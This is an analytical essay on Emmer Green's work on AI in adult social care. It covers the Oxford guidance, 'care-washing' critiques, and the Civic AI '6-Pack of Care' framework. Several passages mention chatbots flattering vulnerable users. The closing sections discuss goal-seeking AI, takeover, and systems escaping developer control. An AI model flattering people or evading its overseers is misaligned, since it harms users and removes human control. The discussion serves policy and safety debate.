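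Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Discussion groups run across the UK for IMPACT's *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* (2026) raised data privacy, bias, cost and the tension between "tech" and "touch". This gives the Project's findings some support, though IMPACT had endorsed the 2024 statement and Hamblin is one of its leads. Social Care Wales' *AI in social care* notes that concerns at the 2025 summit resembled those the organisation was hearing in its own work.

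It is harder to tell whether the guidance has changed what providers do. In *Clear the fog*, a blog post for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, Lobont (2026) calls the pledge "a step in the right direction" but argues that safe use across the sector needs more. Most providers are small and lack the staff to vet products properly. The best tools may go to homes in richer areas with more self-funding residents, which would widen existing inequalities. Lobont suggests a national strategy and perhaps a register of suppliers. A register would help with the "product maze" that managers of small homes described to Green in 2022 if someone checked the products on it, whereas a pledge leaves that checking to the buyer.

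A survey from October 2026 suggests that much of the original confusion remains. The Institute, Digital Care Hub, Care England (a provider association) and Serene Care (the company of Green's earlier co-author Palvi Dodhia) questioned 26 care leaders. Lepone (2026) reports in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* that most used AI daily and felt fairly confident with it despite little formal training. They named unclear governance requirements as the greatest obstacle, and many had written their own policies. Checking AI output for errors, bias and gaps had also created new work for them. With so few respondents, the survey is a weak guide to the whole sector, but the result is awkward for the Project, which had published its guidance 18 months earlier to clear up this kind of confusion.

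There is still very little evidence on how AI affects the people who receive care. The Swindon pilot measured staff time. The September guidance links to a case study of a care home where falls dropped by 84% after it installed a sensor lamp, but this was only one home, and the lamp is a different technology from the chatbots that led Green to start the Project. The only evaluation among the outputs listed in the white paper was about how care providers govern AI, and it was still unpublished in April 2025. To test the guidance, researchers would need to compare homes that follow it with homes that don't on the accuracy of care plans, the time staff spend with residents and what residents think of their care.

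## Arguments about AI and the meaning of care

In February 2026, Green set out the Oxford Project's approach, which she and her colleagues call "care-centric", in a paper for *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* with Tyler Reinmund, Kate Hamblin and the Canadian geriatrician Samir Sinha. The paper is a Personal View, so it presents an argument rather than experimental results.

### Starting from care or from staff shortages

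The paper repeats the white paper's objection to starting from a problem such as staff shortages. It argues that this is too narrow because it leaves out how a change to one task affects everyone else in the care system. In her own article about this work, Emmer De Albuquerque Green describes a care worker at the end of a twelve-hour night shift who has just spent an hour on paperwork that a new transcription tool was supposed to handle. A dashboard shows the tool saving time, but nobody asked the worker or the people she cares for what they needed.

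Green and her co-authors start instead with care itself, which they see as a basic need tied to people's dignity and rights. They want people who give and receive care to help decide what good care is, and policy makers to judge AI by that standard. Their definition of responsible AI is close to the white paper's. However, the white paper ruled out uses of AI that "unfairly breach" the values of care, while Green's March 2026 summary of their definition rules out any use that breaches those values.

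Taken literally, the definition would rule out even a bedroom motion sensor that helps someone live alone for longer. Under human rights law, an intrusion on privacy can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. The definition would be easier to use if it included that test.

Ministers defend efficiency by appealing to much the same values. In the November 2026 announcement from the Department of Health and Social Care, the care minister Alison McGovern argues that paperwork takes attention away from people and that AI can restore it. Besides the Swindon pilot, the department points to Hey Geraldine, an assistant that staff at Peterborough council built from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It answered over 1,200 questions and saved staff about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours in total. The Swindon tool improved equality as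 well as speed, since it was especially useful to staff with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English.

A 2024 study, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*, argues more generally that AI could help to sustain the quality of care as well as its efficiency, because the number of people who need care is growing faster than the number of qualified caregivers. This is the best reply to Green and her co-authors, who call staff shortages a "perceived" problem. If a woman has to wait until eleven for someone to help her out of bed, the shortage has already taken away some of her dignity and choice. A tool that gets a carer to her by nine serves the values of care, even if the buyer chose it for other reasons.

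The care-centric approach gives a better account of what to measure. Peterborough's figure of 300 hours does not measure what changed for the people who draw on care, which is what Green and her co-authors would want to know. But Green admits that co-production takes a lot of time and money, and the Oxford Project needed 13 months to agree its definition and guidance. A care home manager who has to choose software by the end of the month cannot repeat that process and will have to rely on the project's results.

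Green had already applied similar reasoning to robots in *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?* in November 2025. She accepts that some people may like a robot to help them wash or dress, and that robots may become "care collaborators". Her main worry is that governments and care providers will treat robots as the answer to staff shortages and loneliness and stop investing in human support. She also worries that people may end up at home with a machine that doesn't suit them or keeps breaking. She wants more training for care workers and relatives, who will be the first to see whether a robot helps or harms.

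Enthusiasts reply that talking to a robot is better than being lonely. Green does not fully answer this. A resident who has outlived her friends may for now have to choose between a robot and no company, and better funding for human company could take years. Green's emphasis on choice and control suggests that the resident should have the robot if she wants it, as long as the home does not then treat her as someone who has company.

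### When AI companies talk about care

In July 2026 Green wrote the essay *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* with Donald Macaskill of Scottish Care and Anna Steffeney, who runs FamTech.org, an American hub for care technology businesses. They fear that the companies building the most advanced AI are borrowing the moral authority of caregivers while mainly serving themselves.

They call their first concern "care-washing", which is when a company sounds caring to cover up uncaring conduct. They write that chatbots that flatter users and seem human have already harmed vulnerable people, but that long conversations are good for business. Sometimes caring for someone would mean discouraging them from using the product. Technology in clinics and care homes also collects data on how people move, speak and behave, often without a clear way to opt out.

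The authors also worry that people will come to expect less of care. They see care as a relationship that depends on presence and trust, and write that AI systems "do not feel, they do not relate". People who accept that a machine can care may more easily accept that nobody visits. The authors' last concern is that governments may give caregivers even less support if AI looks like a cure-all. Most caregivers are women, and many have little political power. The authors concede that the companies' interest could also make caregiving more visible, and that AI can improve caregivers' lives if its makers put caregivers' needs first.

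The two company documents they cite are very different. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI recommends helping workers who lose their jobs move into human-centred work, particularly care. This is a poor example of care-washing, because OpenAI treats care as a job for people, much as Green does. The concern about caregivers applies better to this proposal, since many displaced office workers moving into care could hold down care workers' wages unless governments put more money into the sector.

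Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, is a better test. The essay describes it as giving Claude "rules of genuine care", but Anthropic relies mostly on explaining its reasons to the model and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. The constitution also addresses the danger that Green and her co-authors stress most. Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage people to depend on it when that is against their real interests. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help.

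Green and her co-authors would probably welcome the aim but object to the claim that Claude "cares". They are right that a published intention does not prove how a product behaves, but outsiders can check the product against it. Researchers could test whether Claude encourages lonely users to see other people, and how often it flatters them. The essay proposes no such test and gives no evidence about how either company's products treat people, so it does not show that either company is care-washing.

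Edward Harcourt, the Institute's interim director, makes a different point that bears on the essay, though he was not replying to it. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, he warns that people can blame AI to avoid facing their own faults. He remembers a notice on a railway station till that told staff to smile when they gave change. People were turning kindness into a routine long before they built chatbots. Standards of care have also fallen without AI, as in the homes a staff member described to Green, which put every resident in incontinence pads because it was easier. Harcourt does agree with Green that a machine's ability to "listen" for hours is not patience, so it lacks the value of a patient human being.

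The authors propose minimum standards specifically for care. They welcome OpenAI's calls for public input into how AI systems behave, but expect an open consultation to favour whoever has the most resources. Green's institute and FamTech.org are therefore running the Caregiving AI Responsibility Initiative (CARI), a pilot that treats caregiving as a high-risk use of AI. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI, CARI will hold research sessions with caregivers and older adults in the United States, recruit partners to test its framework, and advise policymakers and investors. The long-term plan is to establish a Centre for Caregiving Innovation at Oxford.

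Treating all caregiving as high-risk avoids one problem Green saw in the EU's AI law in 2023, because nobody has to predict every harmful use in advance. But companies can choose whether to adopt CARI's standards, and its creators have not explained who would enforce them. FamTech.org also represents technology businesses. Steffeney calls ethical AI the "commercial infrastructure" of a fundable care industry. That may persuade investors, but CARI will need independent oversight to avoid the bias towards well-resourced groups that the essay warns about.

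### Civic AI and the ethics of care

Green's most ambitious project, Civic AI, applies the language of care to AI itself. She and Audrey Tang base it on the work of the American political theorist Joan Tronto. In 1990 Berenice Fisher and Tronto defined care as everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. They divided it into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and finding out how the person responded. If a care home resident stops eating, staff have to notice, take on the problem, arrange softer food or a dentist, and check that she is eating again. Care can fail at any of these points. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with", which concerns the trust and solidarity that care needs across a whole society.

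Green and Tang turn these phases into principles for AI, which they call the 6-Pack of Care. The sixth principle adds to Tronto's scheme.

| Principle | Phase of care | Question about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Noticing a need | What do the people closest to the problem know that institutions have missed? |
| Responsibility | Taking responsibility | Who answers for the system, and what happens if they fail? |
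| Competence | Doing the work | Does it work in practice, and can people audit it? |
| Responsiveness | Finding out how the person responded | Can the people it affects challenge a result and get it put right? |
| Solidarity | Caring with | Can people move to another supplier, and does cooperation pay? |
| Symbiosis | None | Does it stick to one job in one place, and stop when people want it to? |

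AI alignment usually means making a system do what its developers or users intend. In the Google DeepMind talk *Plurality and 6pack.care*, Tang (2025) calls this "vertical" alignment and adds a "horizontal" kind, which means making sure that many AI systems help people cooperate, even when each one serves its owner perfectly. Tang thinks care ethics suits this task because it was made for unequal relationships, and AI works thousands of times faster than people. The comparison has limits because a human carer, though also more powerful than the person she looks after, has a conscience, and an employer or a court can hold her to account.

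In the podcast episode *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), Tang gives the example of ChatGPT, which was trained partly on ratings from individuals, who tend to reward flattery. Tang would rather train AI on feedback from communities, which could reward answers that strengthen people's relationships. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the framework as a complement to existing alignment methods, which it calls "indispensable".

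Green and Tang call their proposed systems kami, after the spirits in Japan's Shinto religion that belong to a particular river or tree. A kami would serve one community and have no goals beyond it. In practice, it is an ordinary chatbot or AI agent with about 700 words of instructions and three short notes about its job. On the project's website, *6-Pack of Care*, Green and Tang tell groups to agree first on who looks after the system, what could go wrong, who can overrule it and when it ends. Groups should also record every time somebody says no to it. If nobody has objected for months, people may have stopped checking.

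The website says that a model may not follow its instructions, so the group must use the software's settings to block anything that must never happen, such as spending money. Groups control how they use the kami, but most would have no control over how the underlying model was trained and would depend on a company that can change it at any time.

Green's closest example of a kami is Dedicate, her chatbot for family caregivers. It draws on advice from organisations that support them, and it should refuse questions outside its subject. When Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast recording, it replied that it didn't know. This limit is sensible, but caregivers also need to know whether its answers are right.

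### The care example and the Taiwanese one

Green's March 2026 article presents the Oxford Project as a case study in attentiveness. For instance, she labels the roundtable "listen widely" and the group that checked whether the final document reflected what people had said "send receipts". She also connects competence to the Project's calls for training, and responsiveness to people's right to choose.

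The example illustrates attentiveness well but does not test the whole framework. The Project began before the 6-Pack existed, and Green says in the podcast that it ran mostly without AI. The article lists a "fix" for each risk, but some of these are only words. For example, participants feared that AI would lead care homes to cut staff, and the fix is a definition that rejects starting from efficiency, which cannot stop an employer from cutting staff. Green and Tang's useful test is to treat a principle as "decoration" if it doesn't change who can object, who must answer, what people write down or what happens after a failure. The Project changed who could object and what people wrote down, but it could not make anyone answer for a failure.

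Two examples Green gives in the podcast support the framework better. When a person using an AI system at home fell, a helper asked the system how to get them up. It told the helper to call an ambulance, which would have been fine as cautious advice in most places, but the area was short of ambulances and none was available. Green also says people fear that care services will send a carer once a day instead of twice because an AI system is there to help. Someone could then lose half their contact with carers even if the system made no mistakes.

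Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where 447 citizens discussed what to do about scam adverts that used AI to impersonate famous people. In a speech at the project's Oxford conference in March, Tang (2026) said that 85% endorsed the main proposals and that such adverts fell by 94% within a year. Tang credits giving people a voice, but Taiwan also passed laws that made platforms share liability for scams and required advertisers to prove their identity. These laws probably caused much of the fall, and the Civic AI project's answers to common questions mention a Reuters investigation which found that Meta had sent the adverts to nearby countries without such rules. The case is good evidence for combining public deliberation with law, but weak evidence about small AI systems that communities run themselves.

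Tang contributed the kami, the software for finding points of agreement, the Taiwanese cases and most of the argument about very powerful AI. According to the website, its manifesto is in Tang's words. Green contributed co-production, examples from social care, Dedicate and an interest in using AI to gather older people's views for a possible UN convention on their rights. In the podcast, Tang explains most of the six principles and Green relates them to care. Green may not share Tang's views on superintelligence.

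Their book was to be called *The 6-Pack of Care, Exercising Civic Care in AI Governance*. In spring 2026 the Civic AI website still listed it as expected that year, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

Civic AI is also in some tension with Green's essay on care language, in which she objects to companies describing their products as caring because AI systems do not relate to people. The Institute wants to extend care to relationships between people and AI systems, and even among AI systems. The project's answer is that it uses the structure of care to decide what a system must do and who can correct it, without requiring AI to feel anything. This is a fair distinction, but a company could say the same about a "wellbeing assistant". Green needs to judge both the project and such products by what people can do when a system fails them.

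### Systems that no community runs

Published criticism of Civic AI is scarce and mostly informal. Early praise came partly from allies. *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026), for example, is an announcement by RadicalxChange, which has Tang on its board. The most serious objections are comments on a DeepMind talk that Tang gave and then posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One reader thought the framework added to existing safety work without solving the central problem of aligning AI. Another argued that AI systems with unlimited goals would have a huge advantage over those that keep to a limited role. A third expected any sufficiently capable system to come to seek goals, whatever its designers intended.

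Others were more hopeful. One reader thought that building AI from constrained systems would reduce the risk of any of them going rogue. Tang replied that modest, cooperative systems can survive if society makes defence easier than attack. That would help, but Tang did not show that society could do this against AI much more capable than the systems defending people.

The project claims only "partial protection" against an unbounded superintelligence. It argues that thousands of separate local systems would be harder to take over than a single central one, just as a varied ecosystem survives a disease better than a field with one crop. This works only if the systems are different. If most kami run on models from the same few companies, one flaw could affect them all.

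Another difficulty is that a kami has no natural tendency to stay small. Civic AI's *Pack 6* acknowledges that people must engineer its limits, and that time limits and caps on resources do not change what a system learned in training. Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* therefore looks to Yoshua Bengio's research programme on AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, and to Yann LeCun's on specialised AI. It argues that specialised systems are technically better as well as safer. The claim that they are technically better is hard to reconcile with AI in 2026, when the most capable systems are general-purpose models that companies increasingly use as agents.

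The framework does offer some leverage when a company or government controls a powerful system. The project recommends that governments buy only AI that outsiders can audit, and that laws let users take their data and contacts to a competitor. A council could already apply the first recommendation when buying care software. Neither measure would restrain a system that had escaped its developer's control, and the project does not claim to solve that problem from within the system itself.
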